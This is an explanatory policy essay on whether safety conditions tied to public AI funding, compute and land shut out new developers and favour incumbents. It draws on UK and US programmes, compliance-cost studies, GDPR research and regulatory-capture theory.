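# Do safety conditions on public support for AI keep new developers out and protect incumbents?

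## Public support for AI developers and the conditions attached to it

Public support for AI developers is money, computing time, investment, contracts or land that a government provides on favourable terms to companies that build artificial intelligence systems. Governments offer it to promote economic growth and national security, and to prevent a handful of companies from controlling advanced AI. Sometimes they attach safety conditions, which require the developer to test, secure or document its system in return for the help. Critics fear that such conditions defeat the purpose of the support, because small companies may be unable to afford compliance costs that are minor for large ones. Whether they are right depends partly on what the conditions require, and current programmes contain fewer conditions than the dispute might suggest.

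A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable, or close to it. Incumbents here are established frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and entrants are developers trying to join them.

### Forms of support and the reasons for them

Computing time is the form of support most specific to AI. Training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised processors for weeks, and few young companies can buy or rent that many. Governments that own supercomputers therefore grant time on them, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor). Britain's public machines form the AI Research Resource, or AIRR. The official guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* justifies it by citing an "acute under-provision" of specialised public computing for AI research. The AIRR's most powerful machine, Isambard-AI at the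 University of Bristol, has 5,448 processors.

A government can also buy a share in a company, as a private venture fund would, or become its customer. The British government opened a competition for government contracts in August 2026, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Land matters because data centres need large sites with a strong electricity supply, and the US government owns many such sites. One company may receive several kinds of help. Potential Sciences, a British startup that simulates chemistry for drug design, got public investment and time on AIRR in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

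Much of this spending is a response to the industry's concentration in the United States and China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in those two countries. Companies there have built virtually all of the top-ranked general-purpose models.

The case for developer diversity, meaning several independent developers and differently built models, starts with the risk of relying on a single model or supplier. If hospitals, banks and ministries all used the same model, a trick that defeated its safeguards would work on all of them. An outage, a price rise or a dispute between the supplier and a government would also affect them all at once. Dray Agha of the security firm Huntress made a similar point about countries, telling the trade outlet 150sec that total reliance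 on foreign companies for foundational models is a long-term security risk. With several suppliers, customers can switch, and researchers can compare models that have different faults. These benefits depend on how independent the developers are. Ten startups that adapt the same freely downloadable model share its flaws, so a government that measures diversity by counting the companies it funds will overstate it.

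### What counts as a safety condition

Safety conditions come in three kinds: evaluations, security of model weights, and documentation. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), contains an example of each. President Joe Biden signed the order in January 2025. It offered companies leases on federal land for data centres able to train frontier models.

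An evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Under the order, a company that owned or ran a frontier data centre on federal land had to sign an agreement with the Department of Commerce to facilitate research and evaluations on the models it developed or ran there. This work would be done with the department's AI Safety Institute, so that officials could assess national-security and other significant risks. The clause set no standard that the models had to meet and left open what would follow from a bad result.

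The order required leaseholders to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and listed model weights among the property to protect. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Bidders were to submit two plans with their applications, one describing the training work they proposed to do on the site and the other describing their security measures.

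These requirements were all conditions, because a company that built its data centre on private land did not have to meet them. A mandate, by contrast, is a legal duty that binds every developer in its scope, whether or not it takes public support. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies that place general-purpose models on the European market to document them, and requires those with the most capable models to evaluate and secure them as well. Because a new developer can avoid a condition by declining the support but can avoid a mandate only by staying out of the market, evidence about the burden of mandates does not apply to conditions without adjustment.

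### What British programmes require

Sovereign AI, the British government's venture fund for AI startups, opened on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. By December it gave its size as more than £600 million, with investments of £1 million to £10 million each. A startup can also receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, enough to occupy the whole Isambard-AI supercomputer for just under eight days. In its first three months the fund received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting those requests would occupy Isambard-AI for nearly seventeen months. Some of the applicants are building frontier models. The government has since doubled the computing time available to startups the fund supports.

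The UK's Sovereign AI fund has so far chosen a mix of companies. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* lists the first seven, including Callosum, which makes software infrastructure for AI and received the first investment, and Cosine, which makes a coding assistant. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reports that the fund added Ineffable Intelligence, a developer of new learning algorithms, in May 2026. Ineffable looks like a possible entrant at the frontier. Most of the others make products or tools, so a test designed for frontier models might not be relevant to them. Twig, one of the smaller companies, is an exception because it uses automated laboratories to design and test microbes, which makes biological risk an obvious thing to check.

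Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* states the fund's conditions in one sentence: companies that receive investment or computing time undergo due diligence, and the fund expects them to comply with all applicable laws, including copyright law. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, described the conditions to Parliament in the same terms in May 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). None of the four criteria for applicants seeking computing time concerns safety. They are relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for the processors.

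The promise to obey the law adds no new obligation. Britain has no statute that requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, so a startup can keep the promise without ever testing. The fund's due diligence could cover such testing, but its pace makes that unlikely. In Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), the fund's chair, James Wise, described a deal in which the team met the founders on a Monday, did its due diligence on the Tuesday and decided on the Wednesday. A day is enough to check a company's owners and accounts, but it is very little time to examine how the company protects its model weights, let alone what its models can do.

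The fund does plan to pay for work on AI safety. In one of the four opening challenges of its £100 million contract scheme, it asks suppliers for ways to manage the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It also names "Trust, Safety & Assurance" among the six sectors it most wants to back. The University of Bristol mentions independent product validation among the services open to supported startups, but the published terms do not require startups to have their products checked.

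The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI make each user's institution responsible for complying with British and American export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The institution must also follow the Trusted Research principles, a set of British rules on vetting research partners, and may exchange data only with locations that the university or the national research funder has approved. These rules govern who can obtain the technology and do not regulate how a model behaves.

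Users must take "appropriate action" to protect their accounts and their material. Material includes any results computed on the machine, so it would include the weights of a model trained there. But the terms set no standard for what is appropriate, and the university disclaims responsibility for unauthorised access to a user's account. Executive Order 14141 at least referred to standards that officials were to identify. Neither the main terms nor the grant conditions excerpted in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* require anyone to test a model. The closest requirement is a general duty to run AI in line with government guidance and law.

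The same terms forbid "any commercial use" of the system and require users to make their results freely available. The grant conditions behind them repeat the ban and reserve the machine for AI safety research and for universities, non-profit bodies and public agencies. Yet the government now gives time on it to commercial companies, which seems to conflict with these rules. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder that runs the application process, describes one access route in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* as help for developing AI products before their market launch.

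It is unclear whether the ban on commercial use applies to the startups. UKRI sends each successful applicant an offer letter containing award terms, which the company accepts by logging in. The university presents its own terms to every user who requests access. UKRI's public guidance does not reproduce the award terms or explain how the two sets fit together. Officials may not count research before launch as commercial use, or the award terms may override the ban. The university's terms do allow written exceptions, but only to the rule that a project must hold a UKRI grant. Some of the confusion is probably due to outdated wording, since the grant conditions still refer to the Frontier Model Taskforce, a government body renamed years before Sovereign AI existed. The unpublished award letter could also require companies to test models, though nothing in the published selection criteria suggests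 this.

Other routes to public computing come slightly closer to a safety condition. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. Its assessors, who were other applicants to the same call, scored how each applicant would handle "ethical or responsible research" considerations. The *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small firms up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing. Applicants had to answer, among many other questions, whether their team could deliver the project safely, and users had to follow the system's operating procedures or risk civil and criminal liability. In both calls, assessors judged a plan before the work began, and neither call provided for anyone to examine the resulting model.

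The quickest route, Rapid Access, has even lighter checks. Small businesses can get 20,000 GPU-hours through it, and officials check only whether a project is in scope, whether the computing would add value and whether the compliance information raises concerns. Guidance from UKRI (2025) set a maximum wait of two months for access; by October 2026 the target was two weeks. The requirement most likely to trouble a small applicant comes from subsidy rules, not safety conditions. The computing time may make up no more than 70 percent of the costs of a small firm's research project, or 45 percent for experimental development, and the firm must cover the rest.

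### The American order and what replaced it

Executive Order 14141 is the clearest attempt so far to combine safety conditions with help for entrants. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to identify at least three sites, if possible, and to choose tenants by competition. Tenants were to pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of the environmental reviews, so the benefit to them was a suitable site and faster permitting.

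The drafters clearly wanted to help small firms. At least one winning bid was to come from a consortium of two or more small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified one applied, and the departments were to give such bidders technical help. Officials choosing the winners had to weigh the effect on competition and whether a bidder already held another federal site. Tenants also had to plan how to offer startups, on non-discriminatory terms, any computing power not needed for frontier training. The same lease thus combined safety conditions with measures to widen the field, although many of the clauses applied only where the departments judged that they served national security or the public interest.

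Nobody can tell from the record how well the combination would have worked. The departments had until 30 June 2025 to announce winners and settle the lease terms. On 23 July President Donald Trump revoked the order, in The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The replacement adds loans, grants and tax incentives to the offer of federal land, but it does not require developers to let the government evaluate their models, and it reserves no place for small firms. A data centre must draw more than 100 megawatts to be covered, and a project can also qualify through a commitment of $500 million in capital. The change removed the provisions for entrants along with the safety conditions. That does not prove that the two belong together, but it shows that dropping safety conditions does not guarantee more room for new developers.

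A separate American requirement, security certification for defence contractors, has a longer history and has bound real firms.

European programmes seem closer to the British pattern. Public bodies in Europe have committed nearly €80 billion to technology investment since early 2025, according to a count cited by the law firm Bristows. The market-research firm ABI Research says the conditions on public AI money there concern value added within the EU and the degree of European control. For the planned "AI gigafactories", large computing centres with public backing, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, requires the host country to commit its support. None of these conditions concerns safety. However, a market-research summary is weak evidence of what individual grant agreements contain, and European governments have less need to require testing in them because the AI Act already requires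 it for the largest models.

### The three positions

Some critics argue that safety conditions fall hardest on new developers, because part of the cost of compliance is the same for small firms as for large ones. Others suspect that incumbents favour the conditions because they protect them from new competitors. Defenders reply that support without safety conditions adds developers whose poor security or testing raises the risk for everyone.

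## The argument that fixed compliance costs keep small developers out

Some costs of complying with safety conditions are fixed, meaning they do not shrink with the size of the firm. A ten-person startup may have to write the same security plan, run the same tests and answer the same questions from officials as a company with thousands of employees. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has persistently argued that such costs make it harder for new AI developers to compete. It invests in startups, which it calls "Little Tech", so it has money at stake. In its policy essays, a16z asks lawmakers to regulate how people use AI and not how developers build models, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and startups cannot.

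Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, applied the argument to state laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. The act would require certain developers to write a safety protocol and describe their tests in detail. They argued that a company with hundreds of lawyers might hardly notice such duties, but many startups have no general counsel, head of policy or communications team. Compliance would take money and staff away from building and selling the product. It would also add to the costs of new developers, who already struggle to afford data, computing power and skilled people.

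Perault, who works on policy for a16z, told Lawfare that the firm wants a level playing field for small companies, not favours or handouts. Some supporters of regulation accept that it can burden smaller actors disproportionately. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, acknowledge this even though they expect that the companies building general-purpose models will need legal duties.

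### How one cost weighs on firms of different sizes

Suppose that a requirement costs $500,000 a year and occupies two engineers full time. The firms and figures below are invented.

| Developer | Annual budget | Staff | Share of budget | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $2.5 million | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Mid-sized firm | $50 million | 200 | 1% | 1% |
| Incumbent | $5 billion | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% |

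The startup spends a share of its budget on compliance that is 2,000 times as large as the incumbent's share. In practice, part of the cost grows with the firm, since an incumbent has more models to test and more machines to guard. But the incumbent would have to spend $1 billion a year on compliance to match the startup's share.

The startup also has to pay at a worse time. If a developer must test a model before release, it pays for the testing before the model has earned anything. An incumbent can cover this from sales of its existing models, but a startup has to use its investors' money, and each extra week of testing adds a week of salaries and processor rental with no income.

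Losing engineers' time to compliance may hurt a small developer more than the financial cost. In a ten-person company, the people who know the model well enough to test it are usually the people building it, so compliance work takes time away from development. Extra funding would not solve this quickly, because the company would first have to find and train a specialist.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) models the decision to launch a product as a comparison of expected revenue with cost. A developer launches the product if expected revenue, *r*, exceeds the fixed cost of development, *C₀*. A new law raises that cost to *C₁* and may also reduce revenue by an amount Δ. The developer now launches only if *r* − Δ exceeds *C₁*, so projects that were only just worth starting are dropped.

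The revenue estimate *r* equals the true revenue plus an error. When the error is large, some of the projects that look least promising, and that the law therefore deters, would have done very well. If nobody could predict success at all, a law that halved the number of new products would also halve the number of hits. A government hoping for a new frontier developer has reason to worry about this, because it cannot tell in advance which of many startups might become one.

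A January 2026 opinion piece in Fortune described PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, faced a bill of more than $344,000 for each deployment project, and later went out of business. This was a heavy burden, but it was not a fixed cost because it recurred with every project. The article also does not establish that compliance costs caused the company to close.

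The same article cites a calculation by researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School that a 200 percent increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a startup's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. If nothing else changed, that 20-point drop means the startup was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. A profitable company with compliance costs that large does not much resemble a startup training its first model.

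### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Direct evidence about AI rules is scarce. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data they need to weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws well. The closest substitute is research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Among other duties, it requires firms that handle Europeans' personal data to secure the data, answer individuals' requests and audit their own practices. Fines can reach 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. A small firm can therefore be fined up to €20 million, which may be more than the firm is worth.

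Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but about 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, roughly 1.1 million more apps disappeared than usual. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much, 40 percent, which suggests that many of the missing apps would have succeeded. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

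The evidence on departures is weaker than it looks. Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied that Google had begun its first large purge of outdated apps around the time GDPR took effect. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, about the same as before.

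Janßen and colleagues had no group of apps untouched by GDPR to compare with. In the year after GDPR, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left, but the share was similar for developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, ranging from 37.7 to 50 percent. They argue that GDPR changed behaviour worldwide, and note that the departing apps had received few updates and were more likely to request sensitive data. A purge of outdated apps and apps without privacy policies would produce the same pattern.

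The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's purge, because Janßen and colleagues found that it also happened on Apple's store, which the purge did not affect. Arrivals halved on both stores between mid-2017 and late 2018. Developers who knew that the law was coming may have held back, as the theory predicts. Or the app market may have matured, since arrivals on Google's store kept falling, to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, long after developers had learned about the law.

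Even if GDPR caused the whole decline, compliance costs would account for only part of it. The law also made targeted advertising harder, and advertising brought in just over two thirds of app revenue. In the model's terms, GDPR raised both *C* and Δ. A duty to test an AI model or protect its weights would raise costs and might delay sales, but it would not restrict a developer's main source of income as GDPR did.

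Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied whether GDPR favoured large companies. Websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. The researchers visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the law took effect, sites' use of vendors had fallen 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

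By the end of 2018, the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared from the market as a whole. They persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, where vendor use was still 6 percent lower and concentration 6.3 percent higher. Small vendors may have adapted, but the recovery has other possible explanations. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to old habits when they saw no penalties, and vendor use had already been growing for years.

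Here small companies lost business because their customers left, regardless of how much the companies had spent on compliance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may expect a large vendor to offer a better product or carry less legal risk. The same could happen in AI if hospitals or banks responded to new safety rules by choosing the best-known supplier. A respected test that startups could pass might have the opposite effect, by giving buyers a reason to trust an unfamiliar company.

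Investors also became more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared the change in European venture deals after GDPR with the change in American deals over the same period, because a general rise in investor caution would have reduced both. Using data up to September 2018, it found that the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States.

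Their final version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found a 26.1 percent relative fall in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The comparison may overstate Europe's absolute loss, since an investor who moved a deal from Paris to Boston would lower one count and raise the other. However, a comparison with countries outside the EU and the United States gave similar results.

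These figures support the claim that a costly rule can cut off funding before a company has a product to sell. They are weaker evidence that such a rule hurts small companies more than large ones, because investment fell at every stage and the youngest companies did only somewhat worse than average. Jia suggested that the fall was partly due to investors' uncertainty about what authorities in different countries would accept as compliance.

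*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) later found that funding rounds with American investors and no EU participation fell by 19.2 percent in the European industries most exposed to the law, relative to less exposed ones. Foreign investors may have found the new risks harder to judge from a distance. If so, clear instructions for complying would reduce that part of the problem, even if compliance cost just as much.

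Perault and Ramaswamy cite research that found small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after GDPR, while large companies' profits fell by less than 5 percent. That fits their argument, but it concerns a single law.

### Which firms carry the heaviest burden

For American regulation as a whole, the compliance burden is heaviest for middle-sized firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, rated how closely each of 19,636 work tasks was related to regulation. They combined the ratings with a federal survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The average was 1.34 percent on a narrow definition and 3.33 percent on a broad one that includes tax work.

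The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. At the peak it is about 47 percent higher than among the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than among the largest. These figures imply that the share is about a quarter higher among the largest firms than among the smallest. If fixed costs alone determined the share, it would be highest among the smallest firms.

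Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions, because many American rules spare small firms, which take on new duties as they grow. They attribute the fall to economies of scale, since large firms hire specialists who handle compliance for the whole company. They found no evidence that regulators' lighter enforcement against small firms played a role. Fixed costs therefore matter, but lawmakers have shielded the smallest companies from many of them.

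A startup loses its exemptions as it grows. A 2024 Fortune article about these findings said that exemptions make it easier for small firms to enter but leave them "a big hill to climb" when they expand. a16z has made a similar complaint about AI rules that apply above a certain size, warning that some fast-growing startups could bear the same burdens as the world's largest technology companies. This matters for developer diversity because a company must grow through the middle sizes, where compliance is most expensive, before it can challenge the incumbents at the frontier.

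The study probably understates what new firms pay. It does not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and it leaves out fees for outside lawyers and accountants, which firms without their own specialists are likely to need. It also covers only existing firms, so it misses companies that compliance costs kept from starting. Still, an average of one to three percent of wages is far below the 20 percent of the budget in the invented example. A requirement would have to be far more expensive than usual to determine by itself whether a startup survives.

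### Whether the findings carry over to AI support

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that safety oversight does not slow developers much. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments, and Abiri reports that most leading Chinese language models passed the government's process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a supervised trial for new products, which cut the average time to market by 40 percent. Firms that completed the trial attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. IBM reports that shared standards for recording data sources cut its time to clear outside data by 58 percent.

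Most of this evidence concerns whether rules slow an industry down, while a16z's complaint is about which firms bear the cost. IBM is large enough to spread the cost of a data standard over many projects. The sandbox is better evidence about small firms, but the regulator admits only some applicants, and investors might have favoured those firms anyway. Abiri also mentions a case that supports a16z. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while officials assessed it. Baidu could afford the delay, but a startup with a year's worth of cash might not survive it.

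Abiri concedes that digital regulation can impose real costs, especially on smaller firms. But, following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Abiri attributes Europe's technology gap with the United States far less to regulation than to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

For frontier AI, the price of computing power is probably a bigger obstacle than compliance. Abiri puts the training cost of the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 at $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. The hypothetical $500,000 requirement would add half a percent to the American figure and about 8 percent to DeepSeek's. Abolishing it would hardly change the prospects of a developer that spends heavily on computing, but it could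 matter to one that competes by keeping its costs low. An extra cost can still do harm when other obstacles are larger, because a startup that can barely afford its processors is the most likely to give up when another bill arrives.

Compliance may also become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the work, including running evaluations, compiling reports and watching for security incidents. They generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think lawmakers could write some rules to take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Automation would help startups most, because they have no compliance department. It would help less with the changes that a requirement forces a developer to make, since a developer whose model fails a test would still have to fix the model, and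 one with weak security would still have to pay for better protection.

This research is hard to apply to public support mainly because it concerns mandates, whereas a startup can avoid a condition by refusing the support. A conditional offer therefore cannot leave a startup worse off than no offer, unless the founders misjudge the cost when they accept. The government can also remove the timing problem by paying before the compliance bills are due. The shortage of engineers remains, because money and processors do not give a ten-person company more people who understand its model.

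The freedom to refuse support only partly answers the critics. A startup that turns it down gets no help catching up, and if richer rivals accept the same conditions easily, the programme will give computing time and money to companies that need them less. How serious this problem is depends on who can apply. Large companies could compete for federal land under President Biden's 2025 order, although it set aside a place for smaller bidders. Britain's Sovereign AI fund supports startups, so an expensive condition there would give an advantage to better-funded startups rather than to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

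## The argument that incumbents want safety requirements as a moat

Safety rules could burden small developers unintentionally, but some critics of the AI industry suspect that incumbents foresee the burden and lobby for the rules because of it. The rules would then serve as a moat, protecting established firms from new competitors. The critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Economists developed this reasoning by studying airlines, oil refiners and truckers decades before anyone applied it to AI.

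### Why firms might welcome regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This challenged the usual view that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter its market. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

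Stigler asked why such industries do not request money instead. American oil companies had obtained limits on imported oil that cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although half as much in cash would have been worth the same to them. He answered that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. According to an essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary, Stigler's most famous line in it overclaims. Some of his own evidence supports a milder conclusion, that limits on truck weight served the railways and also protected the roads. In the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every state limited their weight. Texas and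 Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits on four-wheel trucks were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed best. They were also stricter where roads were poor and heavy trucks would have done more damage.

The largest firms also do not always get the most from government. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest got 3.8 percent. Stigler thought small firms generally have more influence in politics than in the market.

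*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, explained how rules that benefit a few firms attract wider support. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and gain when the law closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same law because they think drinking is wrong. The two groups do not have to conspire, and the Baptists can be sincere. In AI, one company could play both parts if its leaders believe their warnings and also profit from the rules that follow.

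### When a costly rule pays

A rule can raise a firm's costs and still raise its profits. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals sell as much as is worthwhile at that price. A rule that makes each sale more expensive for the rivals leads them to sell less, which pushes the price up. The dominant firm gains if, at its original level of sales, the price rises by more than its own average cost. With simplified symbols, the condition is:

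Δ*R* > Δ*I* × (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

Δ*R* is the increase in what it costs rivals to serve one more customer, Δ*I* is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and *s* is the dominant firm's market share. *e* measures how strongly customers' total purchases respond to price, and *f* measures how strongly the amount that rivals offer responds to it. The expression in the outer brackets is greater than one, so the dominant firm does not benefit if the rule costs rivals only slightly more than it costs the firm itself. If customers can easily do without the product, the rivals' extra cost has to be much larger, because the price cannot rise far.

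Suppose an incumbent sells 600,000 subscriptions a month at $20 and smaller rivals sell 400,000. A 1 percent price rise reduces total purchases by 0.8 percent (*e* = 0.8), and rivals' sales respond by 2 percent (*f* = 2). A new rule costs the incumbent $1 per subscription. The bracketed expression equals 2, so the incumbent gains only if the rule costs its rivals more than $2 per subscription. The table keeps the incumbent's sales constant.

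| | Before the rule | Rule costs rivals $4 | Rule costs rivals $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $22 | $20.75 |
| Rivals' sales | 400,000 | 320,000 | 370,000 |
| Change in incumbent's monthly profit | – | +$600,000 | −$150,000 |

The incumbent can profit even if no rival closes, and it does not have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman give a mandatory product standard as an example of a measure that can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

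The model fits AI safety requirements imperfectly, because much of their cost is fixed. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early literature concentrated on variable costs, which rise with sales. A $500,000 security plan does not make the next subscription more expensive to supply, so a rival that stays in business has no reason to sell less. A fixed cost helps an incumbent mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones. It would protect Anthropic from a startup with little cash but hardly at all from Google, which can pay as easily as Anthropic can.

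### The critics of 2026

The charge of regulatory capture became much more prominent in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the leading companies slow AI development together and admit outside evaluators. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and independent audits. Nine days later, according to Mills (2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*), OpenAI called for American-led technical standards. Because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, AI companies also asked for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360 reported the Trump administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

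David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, had made the charge long before. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported. He was more cautious about motives in a March 2026 podcast, quoted by the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). He said Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but that a system of permits for new models still "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This second claim is about effects, so it could be true even if Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

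Sacks objects most to government approval. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his warning in August that "a DMV for AI" (the DMV is the office that licenses American drivers) would leave models waiting for permission while Chinese developers went ahead. After Amodei's essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wished, without an antitrust waiver. He would rely on market pressure and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

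The columnist Erick Erickson defended that choice in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He says Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote most of the column. It argues that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with what a product does. Liability does have this advantage, but small companies are not always better off under it, because one lawsuit could destroy a startup. A startup that could never pay for a disaster also has too little financial reason to prevent one.

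The column also names Meta as the competitor most exposed to regulation, while noting that Meta made over $60 billion in profit in a year. Meta can therefore afford any audit. A rule would hurt it much only if it restricted the release of freely downloadable models, and objecting to that restriction is different from objecting to fixed costs.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is an unusual critic because he has invested in Anthropic and says he is proud of it. He objects to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI funding groups that campaign for stricter rules. *AI Safety or Market Control?* (Open Magazine, 2026) quotes him telling a Reuters event, "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy." He also said that safety "is a real thing" and asked for care in responding to it, which is not opposition to all rules. Mills also cites Aidan Gomez, chief executive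 of the Canadian developer Cohere, in connection with the dispute over coordination between companies. Gomez has a commercial stake because Cohere is one of the smaller companies that would have to compete with the incumbents under any new rules.

Other critics want the government to do more. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, the antimonopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But they accept that safety talks should take place, and they offer a structure for them "until real leadership arrives in Washington". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and asks whether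 the industry should be allowed to police itself.

If a rule were proved to favour incumbents, Sacks would therefore have a reason to abolish it, while Noah would have a reason to let someone else write it. Only Sacks's reason counts against attaching safety conditions to public support at all.

### How incumbents could use conditions on support

The critics mostly attacked legal duties and the antitrust exemption, but their argument also applies to public support. Stigler thought subsidies usually disappoint established firms because a growing number of rivals share them. The exception is when an "acceptable device" limits who can claim the money. A safety condition could be such a device, since few politicians would want to argue against safety.

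Officials with little technical experience might ask the leading developers to help write the standard, and those developers would propose what they already do. They could then apply for support immediately, while an entrant would first have to build the same procedures. Money intended to help new developers would go to the leading companies instead. Yandle mentions an early precedent, a clause in Magna Carta, obtained by London's weavers, that required all cloth woven in the kingdom to match London's dimensions.

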